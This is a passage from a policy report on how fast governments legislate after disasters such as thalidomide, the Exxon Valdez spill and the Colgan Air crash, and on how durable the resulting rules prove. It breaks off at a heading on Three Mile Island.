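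The studies also largely leave out agency rules and emergency orders, which matter a great deal in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Luca and colleagues counted laws but excluded executive orders, and the disaster studies used broad scores and lists of projects. The studies could therefore understate the response in an industry that already has a strong regulator. If a new technology has no such regulator, stricter control depends on the legislature, so the gun studies become more relevant.

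It is unusually hard for shootings to lead to protective laws, because American politicians took sides on guns long ago and learn little from another shooting. The first serious accident with a new technology might reveal a danger that most legislators had never considered, before the parties have settled on opposing positions. Both differences would make protective laws more likely than the gun evidence suggests. But few industrial accidents provoke as much public grief and anger as the murder of schoolchildren, and an industry can oppose regulation at least as persistently as gun owners do.

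The gun studies are therefore a better guide than the natural-disaster studies if the technology is already a partisan issue when the accident happens. In that case, the makeup of the legislature may matter more than the severity of the accident. If the technology isn't yet partisan, the gun studies are probably too pessimistic about protective laws. The natural-disaster studies can't show by how much, because they contain little evidence about how governments treat an industry that has caused harm.

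## How long it takes from a disaster to a law in force

When governments tighten the rules after a disaster, their speed varies widely. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month of the Christchurch mosque shootings. West Germany took nearly fifteen years to pass a comprehensive medicines law after the drug thalidomide injured thousands of babies.

The table gives the lags for nine well-known disasters, with separate rows for three countries' responses to thalidomide. Some harms have no obvious starting date, so the count for Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, starts on the day doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association. For thalidomide, it starts on the day the German manufacturer withdrew the drug.

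| Event | Date | Deaths or loss | First statute | Months to statute | Months to main rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US | October 1937 | 105 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 | 8 (safety review of new drugs) |
| Grand Canyon air collision, US | June 1956 | 128 deaths | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 | 30 (new aviation agency takes charge) |
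| Thalidomide, US | November 1961 | 5,000 or more babies injured worldwide | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 10 | 10 (approval before sale) |
| Thalidomide, Britain | November 1961 | As above | Medicines Act, October 1968 | 83 | 117 (licensing of medicines) |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | November 1961 | As above | First comprehensive medicines law, August 1976 | 177 | 193 (approval before sale) |
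| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, US | March 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 | 69 (first forced retirements of single-hull tankers) |
| Enron bankruptcy, US | December 2001 | Company with $63 billion in assets | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 | 35 (audits of financial controls) |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, US | September 2008 | Bank with $639 billion in assets | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 | 82 (limits on banks' own trading) |
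| Colgan Air crash, US | February 2009 | 50 deaths | Airline Safety Act, August 2010 | 18 | 53 (1,500 flight hours for co-pilots) |
| Grenfell Tower fire, Britain | June 2017 | 72 deaths | Fire Safety Act, April 2021 | 47 | 76 (stricter approval of tall buildings, under a 2022 Act) |
| Christchurch shootings, New Zealand | March 2019 | 51 deaths | Arms Amendment Act, April 2019 | 1 | 1 (ban on most semi-automatics) |

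If we count only the American response to thalidomide, the median time from a disaster to a statute is 17 months (range 1 to 47), and the median time to the main rule is 35 months (range 1 to 82). Including the British and West German responses raises the medians to 18 and 53 months, and the longest times to 177 and 193 months.

This is a list of successes, so the medians show how long governments take when they act, but not how often they act.

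The lag to the main rule also depends on which rule we call the main one. The oil act's tougher liability provisions applied to any spill after the president signed the act. After Grenfell, the government used existing powers to ban combustible cladding on new high-rise flats in England, 18 months after the fire and well before any statute. Counting these two as the main rules instead would cut the median lag from 35 months to 18.

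### How the sulfanilamide deaths changed a pending bill

The American drug law of 1906 let companies sell new medicines without testing them for safety. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a few outside advisers drafted a replacement, which Senator Royal Copeland introduced on June 12, 1933. One of the advisers, the law professor David Cavers, recounts in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the bill's opponents included drug makers, newspapers that depended on advertising, and apple growers who objected to limits on the lead and arsenic left on their fruit. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their disagreements but Congress had stalled, according to Ballentine's 1981 article in the FDA's magazine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

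In autumn 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counted 105 deaths. The sale was illegal only because the product was called an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it had none. This allowed the FDA to seize it for misbranding, and inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

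The deaths changed what the bill contained. The drafters of 1933 had kept the FDA's role as acting against violations after they occurred, and Cavers believed that anything as ambitious as a licensing system would have been politically impossible. He thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier versions. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had reviewed their safety. The Senate passed it without debate, and Congress put a similar House proposal into the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938. The clause on new drugs took effect that day, and most of the rest took effect a year later.

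Supporters of the bill had much less success with the parts unrelated to untested drugs. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, although supporters wanted the FDA to have it. Apple growers then persuaded a House committee to let courts across the country block the FDA's regulations. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law than accept this. The House passed the clause anyway, and negotiators from the two chambers softened it only at the end.

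Carpenter and Sin (2007) argue in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that the FDA and its allies helped bring about the 1938 Act by shaping how people understood the elixir deaths. This gives them a larger role than the usual explanation does, which the paper calls the "tragedy narrative": a tragedy causes a public outcry, which forces politicians to regulate. Massengill's owner denied any responsibility and said that nobody could have foreseen the result. FDA Commissioner Walter Campbell blamed the inadequate law, linked the elixir to earlier deaths and injuries from other drugs, and argued that more would follow unless Congress required medicines to be safe. He thus used one company's mistake to argue for giving the FDA a power over the whole industry.

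The evidence for a decisive public outcry is mixed. In *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, a page of its official history, the FDA says that an outcry propelled the bill through Congress. Cavers, writing within months of the Act, says the public knew little or nothing about the bill. He found only one front-page story about it in the *New York Times* in five years, which was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers had helped draft the bill and resented the press for ignoring it, so he may have exaggerated. Both accounts could be partly right, because newspapers and radio stations had warned people about the elixir, and a reader could be horrified by the deaths without knowing that a bill existed. In that case, it mattered a great deal that officials and legislators connected the deaths to the bill.

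Cavers also wrote that there was seldom any doubt that Congress would pass some new law. If he was right, the deaths explain much better why the law included a safety review of new drugs than why Congress passed a law at all.

### Thalidomide in three countries

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs. According to EBSCO's *Thalidomide and birth defects*, companies sold it in 46 countries, and it seriously injured an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 newborns. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number above 10,000. More than 2,800 people received compensation in West Germany alone.

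The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. An American company applied to sell the drug in 1960, but the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey did not trust its safety data and kept asking for more. As Global Health NOW explains, the FDA could already refuse a new drug on safety grounds. Controls on drug trials were much weaker, and Tantibanchachai reports that about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in one.

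Even so, the United States passed a new law years before Britain or West Germany did. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, seven months before the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide. He was concerned mainly with high prices and ineffective medicines. The bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when newspapers reported how Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments that October.

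The law still reflected Kefauver's original concerns, although Congress dropped his main proposals on prices. *New Rules for New Drugs* explains that a company had previously been able to sell a drug after submitting safety data, unless the FDA objected. Under the new law, the company had to wait for the FDA's approval, and the FDA had to judge whether the drug was effective as well as safe, although nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. The new controls on drug trials, including a requirement for informed consent, were more closely connected to what had gone wrong in the United States.

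*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) argues that myths about the FDA's role led the agency to obstruct many beneficial drugs for decades. Hooper and Henderson are long-standing critics of the FDA, and a fair assessment should also count the harm that the stricter rules prevented by keeping some drugs off the market. But their objection shows why a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Passing a bill that is already pending saves time, but the bill may have been designed for a different problem.

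Until 1963, Britain had no agency that reviewed the safety of medicines before they were sold. That year the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which *The History of Thalidomide* traces to the birth defects the drug caused. A company that ignored the committee would have broken no law, but drug companies agreed not to test or sell new medicines without its approval. This gave patients some protection within about two years of the disaster, and it also made a statute less urgent. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing began in 1971. Counting only binding rules would put Britain's response at seven years and miss the committee's earlier protection.

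West Germany had passed its first national medicines law in May 1961, six months before the withdrawal. That law required companies to register their medicines but not to prove that they were safe. Legislators had only just settled the question, and in 1964 they amended the law, rather than replacing it, to require reports on testing. Much of the public argument then took place in court, where prosecutors tried staff of the manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, from 1968 to 1970. The comprehensive law of 1976 also brought West Germany into line with European directives that required governments to approve medicines before sale. If we counted the 1964 amendment as the first protective statute, the West German lag would fall from 177 months to about 31.

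The amount of harm can't explain the order in which these countries acted, because West Germany suffered far more than the United States. The most obvious American advantages were a bill already before Congress and a regulator whose powers Congress could extend. Britain had to create a regulator, and its voluntary system let it delay legislation. West Germany had recently passed its own law. With only three countries, we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

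### The oil spills that did not produce a law

The bill that became law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill had already failed after other disasters, so a disaster plus a pending bill does not always lead to a law, though the spill seems to be even clearer evidence that it does. Walter Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, described its history in 1989, while Congress was still debating it.

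As Jones explains in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, his committee held the first hearings in 1975 on a bill that would have made oil companies pay for a fund to clean up spills and compensate victims. The committee approved a version of the bill in every Congress afterwards. The main obstacle was disagreement over whether this national system should override state laws, some of which were stricter.

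In December 1976, the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Massachusetts and leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil, not much less than the *Exxon Valdez* later did. The House passed an oil spill bill by 322 votes to 59. The Senate passed a different version ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile the two. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off France, and in 1979 the Mexican well Ixtoc I began a spill of at least 125 million gallons. The House passed another bill in 1980, by 288 votes to 11. By then, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State had turned attention to hazardous waste. Congress passed the Superfund law to deal with hazardous waste and left out the oil provisions. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil bill until 1984.

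A large spill and a ready bill were therefore not enough to get a law passed. The two biggest spills also happened abroad, so they put less pressure on Congress than their size would suggest. *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons into a famously unspoiled part of Alaska. In June 1989, the United States had three more spills within 24 hours. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, credit these spills and *Exxon Valdez* for the unanimous votes that eventually followed.

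Even then, it took Congress 17 months. The Senate passed its bill in August 1989 and the House in November, but negotiators could not agree on two international treaties that limited tanker owners' liability. After more tanker accidents off New York and Galveston, Crow (1990) suggested in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that these might push Congress to act. Later that month the House agreed to drop the treaties (Los Angeles Times, *Conferees Break Deadlock on Oil Spill Bill*, 1990). The timing fits Crow's suggestion but doesn't prove that the accidents changed anyone's mind. The House approved the final text 360 to 0, and President Bush signed it on August 18, 1990.

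*Exxon Valdez* also changed the bill's contents. Earlier versions mostly covered who would pay after a spill. In 1989, Jones and other House leaders decided to add measures to prevent spills, and the final Act required tankers to have double hulls, so that damage to the outer hull would not necessarily release the oil. Much as in 1938, legislators took an old bill and added measures to address the latest disaster.

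### Later accidents and ready proposals

The 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon killed everyone aboard two airliners. Congress put money into air traffic control and set up a temporary board to modernise it, but left control divided between civil and military authorities. In April and May 1958, two collisions between military jets and airliners killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a single aviation agency the day after the second collision, and President Eisenhower signed it three months later.

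After Enron collapsed, the House passed a fairly mild accounting bill in April 2002. In June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs, and within three weeks the Senate passed a tougher bill 97 to 0. Including the oil act, Congress finished three of the laws in the table only after another disaster of the same kind.

New Zealand acted after a single event, the Christchurch shootings. The government restricted sales of semi-automatic weapons by order six days later, and Parliament then passed a ban by 119 votes to 1. New Zealand's Parliament has a single chamber, so no second house could delay the bill, and a 1997 government review had already recommended banning military-style semi-automatics. Parliament did not approve a national firearms register until 2020, and the register opened in 2023.

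After Grenfell, the government had no comparable bill ready. It commissioned an independent review of building regulations, and a separate public inquiry investigated the fire. Parliament then spent months arguing over whether flat owners should pay to remove dangerous cladding from existing buildings, which was much harder to decide than banning a material on new ones.

### From the statute to an enforceable rule

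A ban written into a statute can take effect at once, as the new-drug clause of 1938 did. If the legislature instead tells an agency to write the detailed rules, the agency usually has to draft a proposal, take comments from the public and the industry, publish a final rule and give companies time to comply. After the Colgan Air crash, there were long gaps between these steps, even though all the rules came from one statute.

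On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one in the house. Investigators found that the pilots had responded wrongly to the stall warnings, according to HSToday. Within 18 months of the crash, Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which called for action on pilot fatigue, training, mentoring and qualifications, among other things.

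The best-known result was a July 2013 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule requiring co-pilots to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. The rule, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), set the usual minimum at 1,500 flight hours, with exceptions for some pilots with less experience. Congress had made this requirement hard to delay, because under the Act pilots would need the certificate three years after the Act became law, even if the FAA had not written a rule by then. The FAA issued its rule about two weeks before that deadline.

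A rule closer to the cause of the crash followed in November 2013, when the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls. Airlines had until March 2019 to provide the training. The FAA had opened the file for this rule in 2008, before the crash, so agencies as well as legislatures can have a proposal waiting when a disaster happens.

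Congress had also ordered a database that would let airlines check a pilot's record before hiring. The FAA did not publish the final rule until June 2021. According to AOPA's *FAA releases final rule on pilot records database*, operators then had three years and 90 days to comply fully, which put the deadline in September 2024, more than fifteen years after the crash.

In February 2019, eight and a half years after the law was enacted, an Atlas Air cargo plane crashed, and investigators named the missing database as a contributing factor, Claims Journal (2021) reported. The pilot had failed training several times at three regional airlines, according to the Families of Continental Flight 3407, a group formed by relatives of the Colgan victims. The law was meant to help airlines spot such a record, though nobody can be sure that the database would have prevented the crash.

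Dodd-Frank, the main American law on banks after the financial crisis, depended even more heavily on rules that agencies had yet to write. Congress passed a bank rescue law within three weeks of Lehman's bankruptcy but took 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank. A central part of it, the Volcker Rule, limits how far banks can trade for their own profit. Five agencies had to agree on the details, which they did in December 2013. Banks had until July 2015 to comply, nearly seven years after Lehman failed.

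Another section of Dodd-Frank told the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies recover bonuses they had paid on the basis of false accounts. The commission adopted that rule in October 2022, and companies had to comply by December 2023. By then Congress had weakened other parts of the law. Dating both rules from the signing of Dodd-Frank in 2010 would therefore be misleading, much more so for the rule on bonuses.

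Companies may also change their behaviour before a rule forces them to. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that less oil spilled from vessels in American waters in 1991–1995 than in earlier five-year periods. The double-hull requirement can't explain this, because it forced no tankers to retire until 1995. The council pointed to other changes, including tighter inspections, the Act's higher liability, and owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, but could not separate their effects. An unusually bad spill like *Exxon Valdez* would also make almost any later period look better. Still, a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to be careful as soon as the liability applies, even if the detailed safety rules are years away.

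## Whether rules passed after disasters last

Later governments can repeal or weaken the rules passed after a disaster. Most of the systematic evidence comes from the United States, where Congress seldom repeals a major law outright. But Congress can narrow a law, agencies can rewrite their rules, and officials can stop enforcing them. These changes are much harder to count. The United States weakened its rules for banks, offshore oil wells and chemical plants within ten years of the disasters that led to them, while its main laws on drug approval and air safety have lasted for more than sixty years.

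### How often Congress undoes its own laws

Researchers who study how long laws last often estimate a hazard rate, the chance that an intact law will lose a provision during a given period. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), the political scientist Jordan Ragusa describes a study of landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006. For each two-year Congress after a law passed, he recorded whether Congress had repealed at least one provision. The hazard rate rose for about ten years and then fell steadily. It was about 25 percent lower when the two parties shared control of the government.

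The risk may fall later because laws become entrenched as people come to depend on them, or because the weakest laws lose provisions early and the remaining ones were always sturdier. A typical landmark law is most at risk of losing provisions about a decade after it passes. If the law followed a disaster, public alarm will usually have faded by then.

The repeal of a single provision is weak evidence that a law didn't last. In 2010 Ragusa estimated a 52 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of that year's health care law if Republicans won only the House, which they did. The estimate was high mainly because the law had roughly 1,300 provisions. Congress did repeal one in 2011, a requirement that businesses file extra tax forms. A count of repeals would include that change but miss the biggest later one, an amendment that cut the penalty for not having health insurance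 to zero.

Major repeals are rarer. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead, found 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years, though they came in bursts. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals increased when the majority party was ideologically united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who took Congress in 1994 fit this description. They went on to repeal two laws that had lasted well beyond their riskiest decade: the national speed limit, which dated from the 1973–74 oil crisis, and the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which had separated commercial from investment banking after the bank failures of the Depression.

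Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives three reasons why repeal is difficult. Legislators can shape a new law to win over doubters, but a repeal offers only a return to the old policy. People who benefit from a law will fight to keep it. The party that passed the law will also defend it, even if it is defective, because it is part of the party's reputation. Ragusa and Birkhead compared five types of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

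The second reason applies less to safety rules than to pensions. People who receive a pension will notice if it stops, whereas a safety rule imposes its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits among people who mostly never learn that it saved them. Even organised beneficiaries can lose. Ragusa thought the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had a good chance of surviving, partly because many Republican districts received them, but in July 2025 Congress ended many of them early.

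Researchers disagree about which laws last longest. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend significant laws written by diverse coalitions than those written by strong, unified ones. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were more resistant to repeal, at least when he followed them for long enough. These findings can both be true, because an amendment can strengthen a law, as when Congress amended the 1938 drug law in 1962 to give the FDA more power.

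Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, tracked all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 and found that the most durable had received lengthy deliberation. Laws written in a hurry after a disaster may therefore be less durable, but some laws passed after disasters, such as the Oil Pollution Act, had already received years of deliberation.

Federal programmes can also end without a repeal, for instance when Congress stops funding them. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003, and found that a programme was more likely to end or have its budget cut as the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created it.

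This research shows that outright repeal is uncommon and depends heavily on who holds power. None of it separates laws passed after disasters from other laws, so it can't show whether a disaster makes a law more durable.

### Four forms of rollback

| Form | How it works | Does a count of repealed statutes include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Congress removes a law or a part of it | Yes, if the part is large enough for the count |
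| Amendment | Congress narrows a law, or an agency rewrites its own rule | No |
| Non-enforcement | Officials stop inspecting or prosecuting, and the text stays the same | No |
| Budget cuts | The agency loses the money or staff it needs to do the work | No |

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977 after a series of corporate bribery scandals. It has not repealed the law, but enforcement has weakened. President Trump paused enforcement in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it that June with a focus on bribes that help drug cartels. The Signal (2026) reports that the unit enforcing the law is down to about a dozen prosecutors, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not brought a case of its own since 2024. Someone who read only the statute would miss this rollback.

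Agency rules are easier to undo than statutes. A new administration can rewrite them without Congress, although it has to follow the same slow procedure that produced them and defend the result in court. Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. As GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains, a new Congress can use this power on rules that the outgoing president issued late in the term, when that president can no longer veto the cancellation. The power had been used only once before Republicans cancelled 16 rules at the start of Trump's first term, according to NOTUS's *How Far Will Republicans Push the Law to Undo Biden's Agenda?* An agency that takes years to write a rule after a disaster therefore risks finishing it just before an election changes who is in charge.

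### Why protection fades and why it sometimes doesn't

The law professor John Coffee thinks financial rules follow a predictable cycle, which he calls the regulatory sine curve. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Banks stay organised between crises, unlike investors and taxpayers. A crisis makes the public angry enough for ambitious politicians to organise it and pass a strict law. Once the anger subsides, the industry regains its advantage. Agencies then write weaker rules than the law's supporters expected, enforcement softens, and the legislature starts to cut the law back.

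Coffee's argument resembles Downs's cycle of public attention, which explains why the public stops defending a rule. Coffee adds that an organised industry then takes advantage.

*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces the pattern back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. After that crash, Britain's Parliament restricted the creation of companies, and the restriction lasted until the railways needed to raise huge amounts of capital. The main American financial laws of the 1930s survived largely intact for about half a century. Congress and regulators began to weaken the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 within a few years.

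The cycle has taken anywhere from a few years to more than a century, so it is a poor guide to timing. Coffee suggests that the laws of the 1930s lasted longer because they were aimed at the vivid villains of the 1929 crash. By contrast, Dodd-Frank was meant to stop one bank's failure from bringing down others, and few voters care exactly how large a bank must be before stricter rules apply. Looser rules also promised easier credit, which is popular with both parties.

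Coffee noticed that Europe had acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 but had not turned back towards deregulation by 2018. He attributes this to Europe's fragmented politics. A single party can control the American government and undo its rivals' work, but no party controls the European Union. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on one crisis and only ten years.

An industry does not always want to undo a reform. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they break up the old arrangements and lead companies, agencies and others to invest in the new ones. Congress deregulated air fares in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set them. Airlines built new route networks around competition, and no strong coalition for the old system remained. The 1986 tax reform, however, did not change the politics behind special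 tax breaks, and Congress gradually added them back.

The same mechanism can protect a safety rule. A shipowner who has paid for double-hulled tankers gains nothing if the government lets competitors use cheaper single-hulled ones again. Rules that require a large investment at the start should therefore last longer than rules that impose a recurring cost, such as frequent audits, which a company can stop paying for as soon as the rule ends.

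### Whether laws made in a crisis should expire

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has nearly the opposite worry. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that Congress responds to financial crises by reflexively expanding regulation with little regard for the cost. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes an "iron law" by which legislators act before they know what went wrong, and so adopt ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The mistakes are then hard to correct because so many people in the American system can block any change. Her description of ready-made solutions is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows, but she sees such solutions as a source of error.

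Her remedy is to make crisis laws and the rules issued under them expire. A panel of independent experts would review them after five or six years, using criteria that Congress wrote into the original law (The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis*, 2018).

Coffee accepts that crisis laws often contain flaws but thinks the flaws are usually corrected quickly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, led to audits of financial controls that proved too expensive for smaller companies. Regulators relaxed the requirement in 2006, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012. Coffee worries that the industry keeps pushing for changes after the flaws are fixed, and removes protections that were working.

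To test the iron law, Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, counted the words in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2016 that impose constraints on firms. She classed ten of 25 important banking laws as crisis-driven because Congress had passed them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. The number of restrictive words grew by 17 percent on average in the year after a crisis-driven law, compared with 3 percent after other laws. Deregulation barely interrupted the growth. The number fell most in the late 1990s, but by the early 2000s it had passed its previous peak.

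The comparison uses only six crisis laws and eleven others, because Romano had to leave out laws passed too close together. Her list also undermines her earlier claim that major financial laws are invariably driven by crises, since Congress passed 15 of the 25 laws on it outside crises.

A bigger problem is that word counts don't measure how strict the rules are. If Congress raises the size at which banks face strict rules, many banks escape them even though no restrictive words are removed. Adding an exemption can even make the rulebook longer. Romano acknowledges that her counts can miss lax enforcement, and her data end before Congress weakened Dodd-Frank in 2018. Her finding that the rulebook keeps growing is therefore compatible with Coffee's fear that the protection it gives shrinks.

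Expiry dates also help a law's opponents, who can end it by delaying its renewal instead of persuading both chambers and usually the president to repeal it. The programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, which Congress authorised in 2006, had an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Romano's plan includes an expert review that this programme did not have, but a favourable review would not force Congress to vote in time. Expiry dates are safest for rules that would do little damage if they lapsed by accident, which excludes rules against rare catastrophes.

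### Banks

Dodd-Frank applied especially strict rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, with support from some Democrats, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, although it let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to some banks below that. Coffee wrote later that year that $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion possibly too high. By then, regulators had loosened the Volcker Rule's restrictions on banks' own trading and had not adopted any of the limits they had drafted on bankers' incentive pay.

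In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2015) studied how agencies wrote the rules on financial stability and derivatives. They found that small pro-reform organisations had joined with other groups in a "stability alliance", which kept the industry from dominating as it had after earlier reforms. Despite the alliance's success in the agencies, Congress changed the law in 2018.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which put it between the old threshold and the new one. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and said that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. It also said that the 2018 law and the way it had carried out that law had weakened standards and made supervision less assertive.

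Saying that the 2018 law caused the failure would go too far. The bank had lost money on long-term bonds when interest rates rose, and the official stress tests at the time focused on recessions with low rates. Stricter rules on ready cash might have exposed the problem sooner, but they would not have erased those losses.

The failure did not reverse the rollback either. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks in July 2023, then abandoned that version after fierce industry opposition, and Congress did not restore the old threshold. A second disaster pushed several of the laws in the previous section through Congress, but this one came after the industry had already won the rollback.

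### Oil wells and chemical plants

The explosion of the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Congress passed no comprehensive law on offshore safety in response, so much of the new protection depended on agency rules. The Interior Department issued the main one in April 2016, tightening standards for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

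The Trump administration relaxed parts of that rule in May 2019, including some requirements for monitoring wells from shore, but kept most of the text. The Biden administration tightened several provisions in August 2023. A company drilling in the Gulf therefore faced three versions of the rule in just over seven years, though all three included the basic requirements for blowout preventers.

The chemical rules changed more drastically. In April 2013, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished a stricter accident-prevention rule in January 2017, a week before President Obama left office. The new administration delayed it, and in August 2018 a federal court ruled the delay illegal. In 2019, the EPA removed most of the new prevention requirements, including independent audits after an accident and studies of safer technology.

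The EPA under President Biden adopted another strict rule in March 2024, but gave plants until May 2027, fourteen years after the explosion, to meet many of its requirements. In March 2025, under President Trump again, the agency announced that it would reconsider this rule too. Slow rulemaking and distant deadlines gave new administrations time to intervene before companies had invested in complying. Neither the 2017 rule nor the 2024 rule extended the programme to ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that had exploded in West.

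The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would also have closed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion. Closing the board would have made it harder to learn from the next accident, even though it would not have repealed any safety standard.

### Nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulation became stricter after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and opponents of nuclear power defended the stricter rules for decades. The political balance then shifted as demand for electricity and concern about climate change grew. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 and became law in July 2024, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The Act was also meant to make licensing faster and cheaper.

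In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to go much further. It had to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation exposure standards, and finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026.

These changes are harder to classify than the chemical rollback, because an agency can decide faster without being less careful and can remove paperwork that never made a reactor safer. Weaker radiation limits would be a rollback in the sense used here. The Three Mile Island rules were more than forty years old by then, well past the age at which Ragusa found that laws become safer from repeal. Like the British restriction on companies, they became vulnerable when the economic value of the activity they restricted rose.

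### Drugs and air safety

Companies still need the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, as they have since 1962. Congress has created faster routes to approval, especially for serious diseases, but it has kept the basic requirement to show that a drug is safe and effective.

One likely reason is that a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA has reviewed it, so the company has a reason to want the agency well staffed. A chemical company, by contrast, can keep operating if the government stops inspecting its plant, and may save money. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help to fund the FDA's reviews. Large companies have also invested in trials and in staff who know how to get a drug approved, so removing the requirements would help their less experienced competitors. Patashnik thinks this kind of investment keeps reforms in place. Prior approval doesn't guarantee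 that rules last, however, because nuclear reactors need it too.

Air safety regulation has lasted. The FAA kept its authority over safety even when Congress ended much of the other regulation of airlines, including control of their fares and routes. Airlines need passengers to trust all carriers, since a crash by one can scare customers away from the rest.

The 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots, adopted after the Colgan Air crash, faced a more direct challenge. Regional airlines argued that it made a pilot shortage worse, and in 2023 some House members wanted to let pilots count more simulator training towards the total. Pilots' unions and relatives of the Colgan victims opposed the change, and the aviation law that Congress passed in May 2024 left the requirement in place. The unions had their own interest in keeping the rule, because it limits the supply of pilots. But the families were still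 lobbying as an organised group fifteen years after the crash. Coffee says the public usually lacks that kind of organisation once a crisis is over.

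## Near misses and accidents without deaths

A near miss or an accident without deaths could warn people about a dangerous technology before it kills anyone. Sometimes only insiders, such as engineers, pilots or a regulator's staff, know that a disaster nearly happened. Other times the whole country follows an accident on the news and learns later that nobody was hurt. By Birkland's definition, only the public accident can be a focusing event, because the public and policymakers must learn of the event at the same time.

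A public scare can change an industry's rules even if nobody dies, but near misses known only to insiders have sometimes changed very little, even when a regulator had thousands on file.

### Three Mile Island

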